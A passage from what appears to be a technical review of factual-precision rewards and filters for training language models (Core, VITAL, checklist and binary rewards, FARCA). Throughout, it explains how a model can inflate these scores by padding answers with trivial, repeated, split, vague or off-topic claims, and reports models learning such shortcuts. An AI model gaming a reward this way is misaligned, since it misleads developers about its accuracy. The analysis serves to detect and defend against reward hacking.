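Core keeps "chemist" over "scientist" because "chemist" has the higher weight. In practice, a language model estimates each claim's probability given each trivial claim separately, and Core uses the lowest resulting weight. Core also subtracts a small amount from every weight, which makes the weights of trivial claims negative, so the optimiser drops them.

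With these weights, Core prefers a whole claim c₁ to its two parts, c₂ and c₃, when:

P(c₁ | H) < P(c₂ | H) × P(c₃ | H)

Core keeps a combined claim instead of its parts when the parts are unlikely to be true together. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an answer saying that a coin landed both heads and tails. Splitting it into two claims gives a precision of 0.5, because one of them must be true. The combined claim has a probability of zero, so Core keeps it and the answer scores 0. A model therefore can't earn partial credit by listing every possible answer, provided the extractor also lists the combined claim.

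For unrelated details, such as a birthplace and a medal, the two sides of the inequality are nearly equal. Small errors in the estimates can then determine whether Core keeps the whole claim or its parts. If one detail is false, the result is 0/1 for the whole claim and 1/2 for its parts.

### Experiments with padded biographies

Jiang and colleagues trained models to write padded biographies to find out how far padding could raise a score. They first wrote two bad biographies by hand for each of five people. One was uninformative, with statements like "Adil Rami can move". The other repeated an easy fact many times or listed alternatives for an uncertain one. They gave these examples to Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, which wrote more texts of both kinds about other people. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to write this way when asked for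 an ordinary biography.

The test set had 112 people of varying fame and nationality. Each cell below gives factual precision in per cent without Core, then with it. Jiang and colleagues ran the same comparison for places and medical questions, which are also included in the rows.

| Text and scoring method | Mistral, normal | Mistral, uninformative | Mistral, repetitive | GPT-2, uninformative | GPT-2, repetitive |
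|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0 → 49.6 | 83.0 → 36.2 | 78.0 → 21.9 | 82.2 → 0.68 | 35.4 → 5.35 |
| Biographies, Russellian split | 53.9 → 48.3 | 75.9 → 43.6 | 78.1 → 26.0 | 78.1 → 2.16 | 40.5 → 7.32 |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7 → 61.3 | 84.8 → 29.6 | 80.6 → 14.5 | 70.3 → 0.35 | 36.0 → 4.37 |
| Places, FActScore | 79.9 → 78.3 | 86.7 → 53.7 | 84.9 → 32.7 | 75.8 → 1.68 | 80.7 → 1.22 |
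| Medical questions, SAFE | 83.4 → 71.3 | 83.6 → 4.23 | 87.3 → 1.76 | 49.5 → 0.0 | 39.5 → 0.07 |

Without Core, GPT-2's uninformative biographies scored 82.2 per cent, far above the 54.0 per cent for Mistral's normal ones. Core cut the score of the uninformative biographies to almost zero. GPT-2's repetitive biographies scored much lower than its uninformative ones without Core, probably because repetition only helps if the model can produce at least one correct fact about the person.

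Even without Core, VeriScore gave some protection against uninformative text. When Jiang and colleagues used its extractor on the texts about places, the uninformative ones scored 67.4 per cent, compared with 78.7 per cent for normal text and 78.9 per cent for repetitive text. Adding Core lowered the uninformative and repetitive scores to 5.1 and 12.7 per cent, and the normal score only to 76.9 per cent. A developer who uses VeriScore may therefore gain less from Core than one who uses FActScore, though the test covered only one kind of text.

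#### Using padding to hide errors

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether padding could offset mistakes. They introduced errors into normal biographies, then added sentences from the model trained to write uninformative text.

| Biography | FActScore (%) | FActScore with Core (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| With errors added | 47.7 | 41.0 |
| With errors and 2 extra sentences | 50.4 | 41.5 |
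| With errors and 6 extra sentences | 54.2 | 42.1 |
| With errors and 10 extra sentences | 57.0 | 42.2 |

Adding six uninformative sentences was enough to offset the drop in FActScore caused by the inserted errors. With repetitive sentences, it took eight. On texts about culture and entertainment, where the original score was 81.5 per cent, it took 50 sentences. Padding hardly changed Core's score, and the errors lowered it by 8.6 points, compared with 6.3 for plain FActScore.

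#### How Core affects normal text

A filter that lowers the scores of bad texts could still be too harsh on good ones. Core lowered the score of Mistral's normal medical answers by 12 points. Repeated true claims may have inflated the original score, or Core may have removed useful true claims. The experiments can't show which, because Jiang and colleagues compared kinds of text and didn't check each score against human judgements.

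Jiang and colleagues ran only one human check on ordinary text, in which a single annotator rated 40 answers for repetition and triviality. Core had removed few claims from half of the answers and many from the other half. Average repetition was 2.80 in the first group and 2.85 in the second, and average triviality was 1.50 and 1.70. These differences are too small to show much, though the researchers treat them as support for Core.

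Core can also greatly change the score of a single answer. For an ordinary answer about North Sentinel Island, the extractor produced 80 claims, including four versions of "The Sentinelese are a people" and one that was just the phrase "Despite the risks". Precision with and without Core differed by more than 80 per cent. A change that large could reverse which of two answers scores higher in training.

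The choice of entailment model seems to matter less. Jiang and colleagues tried three, and the resulting scores for individual biographies correlated at 0.98 or 0.99.

#### What the experiments say about training

In these experiments, Jiang and colleagues trained the models to imitate uninformative and repetitive biographies, without using a reward. The results show that such writing can score highly and that even GPT-2 can produce it, but not that a model trained to maximize FActScore would learn to write this way without examples.

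A model in online training would have to write some padding by chance before it could be rewarded for it. Repetition seems likely enough to arise this way, since the annotator found a few repeated facts in a typical answer from the untuned Mistral model. Text made up of statements like "Adil Rami can move" is much further from how models normally write, and a penalty for drifting from the original model would discourage it.

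### Merging similar claims in a training reward

At least one developer has built a defence against padding into a training reward. In *Baichuan-M3* (2026), Dou, Yang and colleagues describe training a medical model with a penalty for claims that the evidence refuted or left uncertain. They warn of "redundancy-induced dilution", in which a model lowers its error rate by adding many correct but unimportant statements, without fixing any errors.

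Their method converts each claim into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It groups claims whose vectors are similar and keeps one from each group. Each remaining claim has a weight between its vector and those of the answer's sentences, equal to the highest similarity it reaches. The penalty is then:

penalty = (total weight of failed claims) / (total weight of all claims)

Grouping should remove most paraphrases of "She was a scientist". The weights are a less convincing way to limit trivial claims, because they measure how closely a claim resembles a sentence in the answer. If the model writes "She was a scientist" as a sentence of its own, the extracted claim will match it almost exactly and get close to the maximum weight.

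Similarity is also a cruder test than entailment. "She was born in 1871" and "She was born in 1872" differ by one digit, so a loose threshold could group them even though they contradict each other. The score would then depend on which one the method kept. Similarity also might not group "She was a chemist" with "She was a scientist", although the first implies the second.

Dou and colleagues report that their full method reduced errors about as much as a simple penalty did, with much less damage to the model's medical reasoning. But the full method also switched the penalty off for answers that scored poorly on the medical task. They didn't test the grouping and weighting alone, so their results don't show how much either contributed. Liu and colleagues provide the best direct evidence for grouping. In TriQua, they found that merging repeated units slightly reduced scoring error, but they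 weren't training a model to write answers.

### Checking relevance

Entailment and similarity checks don't catch facts that are new and informative but irrelevant to the question. For example, an answer about Lindqvist could include four true statements about the history of glassmaking, which would raise its precision from 0.75 (6/8) to 0.83 (10/12). Core would keep these claims unless the developer added an optional relevance check, which sets the weight of every claim from an irrelevant sentence to zero.

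SAFE checks relevance after it rewrites vague claims. A language model compares each claim with the question and drops it if the two are unrelated. Song and colleagues repeat the example SAFE's developers used to justify this step, in which a model asked about the Eiffel Tower mentions that the Nile is in Egypt.

Song and colleagues object that the check removes claims it should keep. They ran SAFE's extractor on five texts and found that it removed 11 per cent of 211 claims. They judged 58 per cent of the removed claims to be relevant. The rest were tautologies, such as "Castello Maniace is Castello Maniace", or not claims at all, and the extractor shouldn't have listed them.

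One of the relevant claims SAFE removed was that Castello Maniace in Sicily was built between 1232 and 1239. It came from an answer to a question about how the most beautiful castles looked inside. Song and colleagues count the removal as a mistake because the castle was an example of the beauty the question asked about. But someone who wanted to know about furniture and treasures might agree with SAFE. A relevance prompt therefore has to specify whether a claim must help answer the question or only be about the right subject.

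*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) makes a different objection, that the check isn't worth running because current models don't write completely irrelevant statements. Song and colleagues hadn't seen any either. This is a reasonable argument for leaving the check out of an evaluation, but training can change what a model writes. Amatya and colleagues found filler claims in many long answers from models trained for factuality. Most filler is harder to spot than the Nile example because it stays close to the topic.

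The cost of a mistaken relevance judgement depends on what the reward does with the claim. The four statements about glassmaking could have three different effects:

| Treatment of irrelevant claims | Precision |
|---|---|
| Count as supported | 10/12 = 0.83 |
| Remove | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Count as failed | 6/12 = 0.50 |

Removing irrelevant claims before scoring means that filler neither raises nor lowers the reward, even if it is false. Counting them as failures discourages filler, but a claim wrongly judged irrelevant then lowers the reward as much as a false one. At the rate that Song and colleagues found, the relevance check would wrongly reject about 6 per cent of all claims, or two or three in a biography with 40 claims. That is probably too many for a reward that has to separate answers with similar scores. Removing irrelevant claims is safer unless the relevance check is very accurate.

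### Giving important claims more weight

Some relevant claims matter much more than others. If someone asks how many planets the solar system has, and the model replies "nine" and adds twenty correct statements about the planets, its factual precision is 20/21 even though its answer to the question is wrong.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues address this with a set of measures called VITAL, which they introduce in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025). A language model ranks the claims in an answer by how much they matter to the question and labels each one vital, okay or less important. Its instructions are to ignore whether the claim is true, so a wrong answer to the question is still vital. VITAL then provides four measures:

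- the share of vital claims that the evidence supports
- the share of vital facts from the source documents that the answer includes
- whether any vital claim is unsupported
- whether any vital fact is missing

To test them, Wanner and colleagues had GPT-4o write a long answer to each of 6,733 questions. GPT-4o then made two altered versions of each answer, one with the most important information removed and one with it falsified. For example, one question asked which tribe Geronimo belonged to. The only change in the false version was from "Apache" to "Sioux" in the first sentence. The table gives percentages.

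| Questions and measure | Normal answer | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions with one answer** | | | |
| FActScore | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Vital claims supported | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Vital facts included | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0 | 42.2 | 89.5 |
| **Open-ended questions** | | | |
| FActScore | 83.6 | 83.6 | 78.8 |
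| Vital claims supported | 82.7 | 82.9 | 75.4 |
| Vital facts included | 40.9 | 29.9 | 37.9 |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 52.7 | 45.5 | 73.8 |

For questions with one answer, falsifying the key fact lowered FActScore by 6 points and the share of supported vital claims by 24 points. For open-ended questions, the drops were only 5 and 7 points. The labels help less with open-ended questions because so many claims count as vital. An open-ended answer has about 11 vital claims out of 29, compared with 4 out of 22 for a question with one answer. Wanner and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether a person's job, birthplace or achievements matter most in a biography. VITAL would therefore probably do little for a general request to describe Lindqvist, but could help a lot with "What did Lindqvist win the Linnaeus Medal for?"

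The test also favours VITAL somewhat, because GPT-4o both chose which fact to alter and labelled the importance of the claims. If it misjudged what a reader would care about, it could have made the same mistake in both steps.

Neither precision measure detects missing facts, so a model trained on the precision of vital claims could still leave out a key fact in which it has low confidence. Measuring how many vital facts an answer includes would reveal the omission, but this requires a list of facts from source documents.

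#### Measuring what an answer should include

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) build such a list in *Beyond Precision*. They retrieve documents about the question, extract facts from them, and group near-duplicates so that each fact appears once. A language model rates every fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, which is how central the fact is to the topic. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, they combine them:

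importance = α × relevance + β × salience

Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts the answer includes, divided by the total importance of all facts on the list. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and the list for Lindqvist has four facts: her profession (importance 1), her medal (0.75), her birthplace (0.5) and her fondness for skating (0.125). An answer that includes only her profession and birthplace has an ordinary recall of 2/4, or 0.50, and a weighted recall of 1.5/2.375, or 0.63.

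Repeating a fact can't raise this score, as it can with F1@K, because the list is fixed before the answer is scored. But a good answer can match the list poorly. On biographies, the six models Jafari and colleagues tested included only 3 to 11 per cent of the listed facts, with all facts weighted equally. Scores that low may not distinguish well between answers to the same prompt. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar checklist for each question as part of a training reward.

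VITAL and weighted recall both leave the choice of weights open. Wanner and colleagues say it is unclear where the values should come from and suggest that they may depend on the kind of question. The choice matters in training because, if background claims count for very little, a model can add colourful but uncertain details with almost no risk to its reward.

### What a filter can wrongly remove

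Whether a claim is trivial depends on the question. "Lindqvist was a scientist" adds nothing to a biography that already calls her a chemist, but it is the right answer to "Was Lindqvist a scientist or a painter?" Jiang and colleagues' list of trivial claims for biographies includes the template "[topic] is a star". If a developer reused that list for astronomy, Core would drop the correct answer to "What is Betelgeuse?" VITAL labelled the claim that "I Wanna Dance with Somebody" is a song as less important. That was sensible only because the question asked who wrote it.

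Developers can avoid the worst of these mistakes by writing a separate list of trivial claims for each kind of question and protecting any claim that directly answers the question. Removing duplicates first would prevent repeated rewards for the same protected claim.

However, a short list misses some trivial claims. "She studied chemistry", "She worked in a laboratory" and "She published her results" are safe guesses about almost any chemist. Core would probably keep all three, because they don't follow from the claim that she was a person or from one another. If the verifier accepted them, the filtered Lindqvist answer's score would rise from 4/6 to 7/9, or 0.78.

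#### True claims lost because of false ones

Core selects claims before anyone knows which are true, and it usually keeps the more specific ones. Suppose an answer says that Lindqvist was a scientist and a chemist, but she was a physicist. Without a filter, those two claims score 1/2. Core drops the true claim and keeps only "She was a chemist", so the score becomes 0/1.

In training, removing implied claims could make the model less specific. Suppose an answer has seven claims with no overlap, five of them supported, including that Lindqvist was a scientist. The model assigns an 80 per cent probability to her being a chemist. Without a filter, adding that claim raises expected precision slightly, from 5/7 (0.714) to 5.8/8 (0.725). With Core, the new claim replaces "She was a scientist" and expected precision falls to 4.8/7 (0.686). The model would therefore score higher by staying vague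 unless that probability was 100 per cent. Larger claims create the same incentive, and removing implied claims can restore it even when the extractor splits answers finely.

One possible solution is to remove overlaps after verification, with different rules for claims that pass and claims that fail:

- If a supported claim implies another supported claim, keep the more specific one.
- If an unsupported claim implies another unsupported claim, keep the more general one.

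If Lindqvist was a chemist, the answer gets credit once, for the specific claim. If she was a physicist, "She was a scientist" still counts as supported and "She was a chemist" as failed. An invented medal counts as one failure instead of three, because the claims about its date and reason both imply that she won it. In the example above, adding "She was a chemist" would give an expected precision of 0.696. That is better than 0.686 but still below the 0.714 for leaving it out, because a correct specific claim gets no more credit than the general one it replaces.

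None of the studies discussed here tested this rule. It would also require more verification than Core, because the verifier would have to check every claim, including repeats, before the filter could remove any.

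## Turning claim verdicts into a reward

The extractor, filters and verifier reduce an answer to two counts, the number of claims (T) and the number of those claims that are supported (S). For the Lindqvist answer, split into small claims and with the opinion removed, T is 8 and S is 6. The reward formula turns these counts into one number, and the choice of formula determines whether a model gains or loses reward by adding another claim.

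Suppose the next claim has probability q of being supported. Adding it raises T by 1 and, on average, S by q. Over thousands of training prompts, a model tends to make more of the kinds of claim that raise its expected reward and fewer of the kinds that lower it, even though it doesn't calculate these effects.

### When one more claim pays

For plain precision, adding a claim raises the expected reward only when q > S/T, since only then is (S + q)/(T + 1) greater than S/T. Evasive wording raises the reward at the same threshold. Comparing the expected reward with and without the claim also gives the conditions for other formulas. The last column of the table shows how likely a claim must be before it is worth adding to the Lindqvist answer.

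| Reward | Formula | A new claim raises it when | Lindqvist answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | S/T | q > S/T | 0.75 |
| Smoothed precision | S/(T + 1) | q > S/(T + 1) | 0.67 |
| F1@K, while S is below K | 2S/(T + K) | q > S/(T + K) | 0.33, with K at 10 |
| Fixed cost e per claim | S − eT | q > e | 0.50, with e at 0.5 |
| All-or-nothing | 1 if S = T, otherwise 0 | never | never |
| Detail term | log(1 + S) | q > 0 | always |

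Some rewards subtract the share of failed claims instead of adding the share of supported ones. *Baichuan-M3* describes this as the standard penalty for hallucination. The failed share is 1 − S/T, so the condition is the same as for precision.

Chen and colleagues use smoothed precision, which avoids dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. Smoothing also lowers the scores of short answers. An answer with one claim that is certain to be true scores 0.50 instead of 1, while an answer with 19 such claims scores 0.95. Amatya and colleagues rewrite the formula as P × T/(T + 1), where P is precision and T is the number of claims. This shows that when two answers have the same precision, the one with more claims always scores higher.

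Adding a claim raises the expected F1@K if the claim's probability of being true is more than half the current F1. With K at 10, the Lindqvist answer has an F1 of 0.67, so the model gains from adding even a claim that is almost twice as likely to be false as true.

An all-or-nothing reward, by contrast, requires every claim in an answer to be correct. If errors are independent, the chance of that is the product of each claim's probability of being correct. Adding a claim that is correct with probability q multiplies the product by q, which can't raise it and leaves it unchanged if the claim is certain.

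The detail term does the opposite, because it rises with every supported claim and ignores failed ones. Chen and colleagues multiply it by a small weight λ and add it to smoothed precision. The threshold then becomes:

q > [S/(T + 1)] / [1 + λ(T + 2) log((S + 2)/(S + 1))]

For the Lindqvist answer, this lowers the threshold from 0.67 to 0.66 when λ is 0.01, and to 0.59 when λ is 0.1. These are the two weights Chen and colleagues tried, though they left the term out of their main model.

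### Splitting, repeating and omitting

All these thresholds concern the chance that a claim is supported, not whether it is new, because S and T don't record novelty. The next table shows changes to the Lindqvist answer that give the reader no new information.

| Change | S of T | Smoothed precision | F1@10 | S − 0.5T | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 8 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 0 |
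| One true claim split into three | 8 of 10 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 3.0 | 0 |
| One true claim stated three times | 8 of 10 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 3.0 | 0 |
| One false claim worded so that the extractor skips it | 6 of 7 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Five repeats of true claims | 11 of 13 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 4.5 | 0 |

Splitting a true claim into three has the same effect as stating it three times, since both add two to S and two to T. Skipping a false claim lowers T by one, and so would an extractor that merged the two false claims. Claim size, repetition and checkability all affect the reward through these counts, so a developer who solves the problem with one of them leaves the model two other ways to change the counts.

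The five repeats also show that a penalty for each claim can restrain guessing without preventing repetition. A penalty of 0.5 stops the model from adding a claim with a 40 per cent chance of being supported. But a repeat of something already known to be true has a chance close to 100 per cent, so each one adds about 1 − e to the reward, or 0.5 here. Raising the penalty to 1 would remove this gain, but the reward would then be S − T, which is minus the number of failed claims, so an answer with no claims would get the highest possible score. Only a filter such as Core, or a reward that doesn't count the answer's claims, can deal with repeats.

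The all-or-nothing reward stays at 0 throughout the table because at least one error remains. If it relied on extracted claims, it would rise to 1 if both errors were worded so that the extractor skipped them.

Other terms in a reward can offset padding, depending on the length of the answer. Chen and colleagues add 0.1 when a language model rates the answer above one from the original model. In the table, five repeats raise smoothed precision by 0.12, so they would increase the total reward even if they made the answer lose that comparison. In a longer answer with 24 of 32 claims supported, the same five repeats would add only 0.04, so losing the comparison would lower the total reward.

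### A fixed cost per claim

*Think Through Uncertainty* uses this kind of reward. Liu and Wang train a model to reason about a question, then list its own claims with a confidence score for each. Each claim has a verdict z, which is 1 if the claim is supported and 0 if not. The reward is the sum of z − e over all the claims, with e set at 0.6, so a supported claim adds 0.4 and an unsupported one subtracts 0.6.

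The whole answer gets −1 instead if its format is wrong or if another language model scores it below 0.7 on any of three checks: whether the answer is relevant, whether its claims are verifiable, and whether they match the preceding reasoning. Liu and Wang added the relevance check because a model could otherwise earn reward for true but irrelevant statements.

None of the three checks is aimed at repetition. A repeated claim can be relevant, verifiable and faithful to the reasoning, and it earns another 0.4. The dependence on the claim count is stronger here than with precision, because the sum can also be written as:

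S − eT = T × (P − e)

At a given precision above 0.6, an answer with twice as many claims gets twice the reward. An answer with ten claims, all correct, gets 4, while one with 30 claims and six errors gets 6. A model that learned to split each true claim into two smaller ones would double the reward from those claims. In this setup it wouldn't need to exploit the extractor, because it writes the list of claims itself.

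The formula also favours vague claims over precise ones. A worked example in Liu and Wang's prompt, about the 1886 Haymarket Riot in Chicago, gives a confidence of 0.4 to the claim that police killed two demonstrators the day before and 0.95 to the claim that they killed several. If these confidences are accurate, the first claim has an expected reward of −0.20 and the second +0.35. Preferring "several" is reasonable when the number is in doubt. But a precise claim with a 90 per cent chance of being true also has a lower expected reward than a vague one with a 99 per cent chance, because the formula gives no credit for precision.

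#### Results and the choice of cost

Liu and Wang compared their system with the published results of Chen and colleagues for the same Llama model. These are the shares of claims supported, in per cent:

| Test | Chen and colleagues | Before the claim-cost stage | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 77.1 | 82.5 | 84.4 |
| LongFact | 79.4 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| Biographies | 47.1 | 64.7 | 65.9 |

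The final model did much better, but most of the improvement came before the stage that used the claim penalty. Earlier stages taught the model to list relevant, checkable claims and to give confidence scores that matched their accuracy. The system also raises precision by dropping claims with a confidence below 0.8 when it answers a user. The results aren't fully comparable either, because Liu and Wang scored the claims their model listed, whereas Chen and colleagues used claims produced by VeriScore's extractor.

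They also tried penalties from 0 to 1 and measured recall against reference lists of facts. A penalty of 0.6 gave the best balance between accuracy and recall. At 1.0 the model became too cautious and recall fell, as expected from the arithmetic.

A term added for another purpose can cancel the cost. In one experiment, Liu and Wang gave each claim a bonus of 1 − (z − p)², where p is the model's stated confidence, to reward honest confidence scores. If p equals the true probability q, the expected reward for a claim becomes:

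q + 1 − q(1 − q) − e = 1 + q² − e

With e at 0.6, this value is never below 0.4, so even a hopeless guess earns a positive reward as long as the model gives it low confidence. Liu and Wang don't discuss this effect. They report a different problem, that about 95 per cent of the confidence scores rose above 0.9, and they moved confidence training to a separate stage.

#### Repetition in a related reward

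There is some direct evidence that this type of reward encourages empty statements. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes training small models to reason from a supplied text. Each sentence of the reasoning received +1 if it was faithful to the text and −1 otherwise, so adding a sentence raised the expected reward whenever it had more than a 50 per cent chance of passing. The models learned to produce sentences that were correct but added no information.

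The researchers responded with a penalty for sentences that resemble earlier ones. The penalty builds up only when several sentences resemble the same earlier one, because a useful step in a long chain of reasoning is often similar to several previous steps and would otherwise be penalised for each. A reward for long answers would need similar care, since a good biography of Lindqvist may mention her medal more than once.

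### Judging the whole answer at once

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Tong Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) use a Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, which doesn't extract or count claims. Before training, they search Google for pages relevant to each prompt and save them. During training, a program picks the eight most relevant passages for each answer, and a language model checks the whole answer against them. The reward is 0 if the model finds a contradiction and 1 if it doesn't.

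Splitting or repeating a claim can't raise this reward, because it isn't calculated from a count of claims. Judging each answer in one step also makes training two to four times faster than with VeriScore.

The reward most strongly discourages the claims least likely to be right. Suppose an answer has 20 independent claims, each with a 95 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is only 36 per cent. Replacing one with a claim that has a 50 per cent chance would cut this to 19 per cent, and deleting that doubtful claim would double the expected reward. Deleting a claim that was certain to be right would gain nothing. But the reward also offers nothing for keeping strong claims, so the penalty for drifting from the original model has to discourage dropping them.

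The results fit this description. In biographies written by Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The table compares this reward with using VeriScore's precision as the reward. AlpacaEval measures how often a language model prefers the evaluated model's answers to a reference model's answers.

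| Qwen3-8B | Incorrect claims in long answers (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9 | 54.7 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6 | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5 | 53.9 |

In one comparison, a drift penalty weight of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers, and a weight of 0.003 prevented them. The main run with Qwen3-8B used 0.001 without this problem, so a developer probably has to find the right weight for each model.

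#### Why a binary score isn't enough

Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried making VeriScore binary, with a reward of 1 whenever at least half the claims were supported. Answer quality still fell. Like precision, the binary reward can be raised by repeating true claims. An answer with six of 14 claims supported fails, but repeating a true claim twice brings it to eight of 16, and it passes. An answer with six true claims can also include six false ones and still receive the full reward.

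Another variant kept the claim list but penalised only contradicted claims, and the model learned to add true statements of little relevance. A third kept the whole-answer judgement but used a scale from 0 to 10, and the model raised its score by writing in styles that the judge rated higher. Chen, Asai and colleagues conclude that the reward needs both a judgement of the whole answer and a score with only two values.

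Checking only for contradictions lets some false claims go unpenalized. Search results are often inconclusive and, as the VeriScore study found, seldom contradict a claim outright. The binary reward doesn't penalize a true claim that the saved pages don't mention, which is fairer than counting it as a failure. But it also doesn't penalize an invented detail about an obscure chemist if the pages don't mention it.

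A later comparison found much smaller benefits. *Only Say What You Know* reports F1@K for both rewards, averaged over five sets of questions:

| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The choice of F1@K doesn't explain why the later comparison differs from the original study. With K at 20, the original study's change from 8.8 correct claims out of 30.0 to 8.6 out of 13.6 would raise F1 from about 35 to 51 on a 100-point scale. In the later comparison, F1 for biographies by Qwen3-8B rose only from 39.9 to 40.1. For evaluation, the two studies used different evidence and different language models to extract and check claims. The binary reward resists padding by design, but how much it affects accuracy is uncertain.

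### Scoring against a fixed list

If a model can too easily inflate the number of claims in its answer, a reward can instead count facts from a checklist made before training. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (KLCF), from a team at Baidu, builds the checklist by having the original model answer each question eight times, extracting the claims and checking them against Wikipedia. It keeps the supported claims, then removes duplicates and unimportant facts. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this reduced about 38 supported claims per question to a checklist of 11.

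During training, a verifier marks each item on the checklist as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it, or missing. The factual part of the reward combines three scores:

- recall: consistent items divided by all items on the list
- precision: consistent items divided by consistent and contradicted items
- truthfulness: the average score that a separate model gives to the claims extracted from the answer, from 0 for probably false to 1 for probably true

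The best version gives truthfulness a weight of 0.5, and recall and precision 0.25 each. Smaller terms reward general quality and penalise formatting errors and excessive length.

As with weighted recall, repeating or splitting a fact can't raise the first two scores. But truthfulness is an average over extracted claims, so, as with precision, any claim that scores above the current average raises it. Suppose an answer has eight claims with an average of 0.75. Repeating a fact that scores 1 five times raises the average to 0.85, which is worth 0.048 after weighting. Covering one more item on a list of 11 adds 0.023 through recall, so the five repeats are worth about as much as the recall from two new facts. The length penalty might not stop this, because it starts only at 850 tokens, or several hundred words.

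The team tested the parts separately on the 14-billion-parameter model. The recall and precision figures below are from LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, and use extracted claims with K = 32.

| Training reward | FActScore (%) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| FActScore | 54.8 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Checklist only | 48.8 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
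| KLCF, all three scores | 61.2 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

Training on the average alone made the model much more accurate but much less informative. The average's marginal condition predicts this, because fewer claims are worth adding as the average rises. The checklist offsets this effect by rewarding each listed fact, no matter how accurate the rest of the answer is.

A simpler way to encourage detail, however, came close to the full KLCF method. Another experiment started from a model that had already learned to reason step by step and added the number of claims to a FActScore reward. This gave F1 scores of 0.61 on LongWiki, 0.69 on LongFact and 0.25 on a set of harder questions, compared with 0.65, 0.69 and 0.24 for KLCF. These scores also count extracted claims, so they can't show whether the simpler reward produced more repetition. A language model also compared each method's answers with the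 starting model's. On LongFact, it preferred KLCF's answers in 79 per cent of cases and the simpler method's in 70 per cent.

The checklist reward is also faster to compute, taking 127 seconds per training step compared with 1,056 for FActScore. But preparing the checklists takes about 20 hours, and they include only facts that the original model could already produce. If none of its eight answers mentioned Lindqvist's medal, an answer would earn no credit for mentioning it.

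### Deciding which words earn the reward

The whole-answer rewards described so far give each answer a single number, and standard GRPO then applies the same advantage to every word. If a mostly accurate biography with a wrong birth year scores above its group's average, training reinforces the error too. FARCA, from Xie and colleagues, tries to avoid this by linking each claim to the words that express it.

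FARCA checks a model's reasoning on questions with known answers. GPT-4o extracts the claims and marks the words each one came from. A verifier then gives each claim a score r between −1 (contradicted) and +1 (supported). Next, the system removes the most relevant sentence from the evidence and checks the claim again. If the score hardly changes, the original verdict probably didn't rest on that evidence, so the claim gets a low reliability weight w on a scale from 0 to 1.

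The average of w × r over all claims becomes part of the answer's reward, along with points for a correct answer and correct formatting. GRPO turns the total into an advantage A. For the words behind each claim, FARCA replaces A with:

(1 − w) × A + w × r × |A|

When w is high, a claim's own verdict largely determines whether training makes its words more or less likely. Words shared by several claims get the average of those claims' values, and words outside any claim keep A.

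Suppose FARCA processes the sentence "She was born in Uppsala in 1871" in an above-average answer, where A is 0.80. Let r be 0.9 for a true claim and −0.9 for a false one, and let w be 0.7 for both. The table compares an extractor that turns the sentence into one claim with an extractor that splits it into two.

| Words | One claim | Two claims |
|---|---|---|
| "She was born in" | −0.26 | +0.24 |
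| "Uppsala" | −0.26 | +0.74 |
| "1871" | −0.26 | −0.26 |

If the extractor produces one claim, training discourages the correct birthplace along with the wrong year. If it produces two, training reinforces "Uppsala" and discourages only "1871". The extractor now affects which words the model learns to use as well as the overall score, so an error in matching claims to words would reward or penalise the wrong words. Xie and colleagues matched 98.3 per cent of the extracted claims to their source words, though some of those matches may be wrong.

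Text that the extractor skips receives the answer's full advantage, whether positive or negative. In an answer with an advantage of 0.80, a vague sentence without claims keeps the full 0.80, slightly more than the 0.74 for a true, well-supported claim. In a below-average answer, the vague sentence gets the full negative value, while a supported claim can still gain. FARCA therefore doesn't consistently favour vague text, but within good answers it reinforces unchecked sentences at least as strongly as checked ones.

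Xie and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on four factuality benchmarks. FARCA averaged 25.4, compared with 23.6 for the strongest earlier method and 23.2 for GRPO without factual rewards. When they gave every word in a sentence the average value of that sentence's claims, the score fell to 24.4. Linking claims to exact words accounts for a little under half of the gain over plain GRPO. The benchmarks mostly test short answers, so they don't show how much FARCA would help with biographies.

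The number of claims still matters in FARCA because its factual reward is an average. Adding a well-supported claim raises that average whenever the claim scores above it, and a repeated fact usually will. The words that repeat the fact can also receive a positive value of their own. The incentive to repeat facts is limited because the factual average can't exceed 1 and a correct final answer is worth two points more than a wrong one. The second limit doesn't apply to a request for a biography, which has no single correct answer.

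## What models learn when trained on these rewards

Judging by the reward formulas, a model could learn four shortcuts: adding general truths, drifting off topic, saying less and repeating itself. Researchers have seen the first three in models trained to write more factual answers, but have seen repetition only in models trained for related tasks. Nobody knows how common these shortcuts are, because most reports rest on a few examples and because the training changed the models very little in the largest independent test.

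### Five versions of one reward

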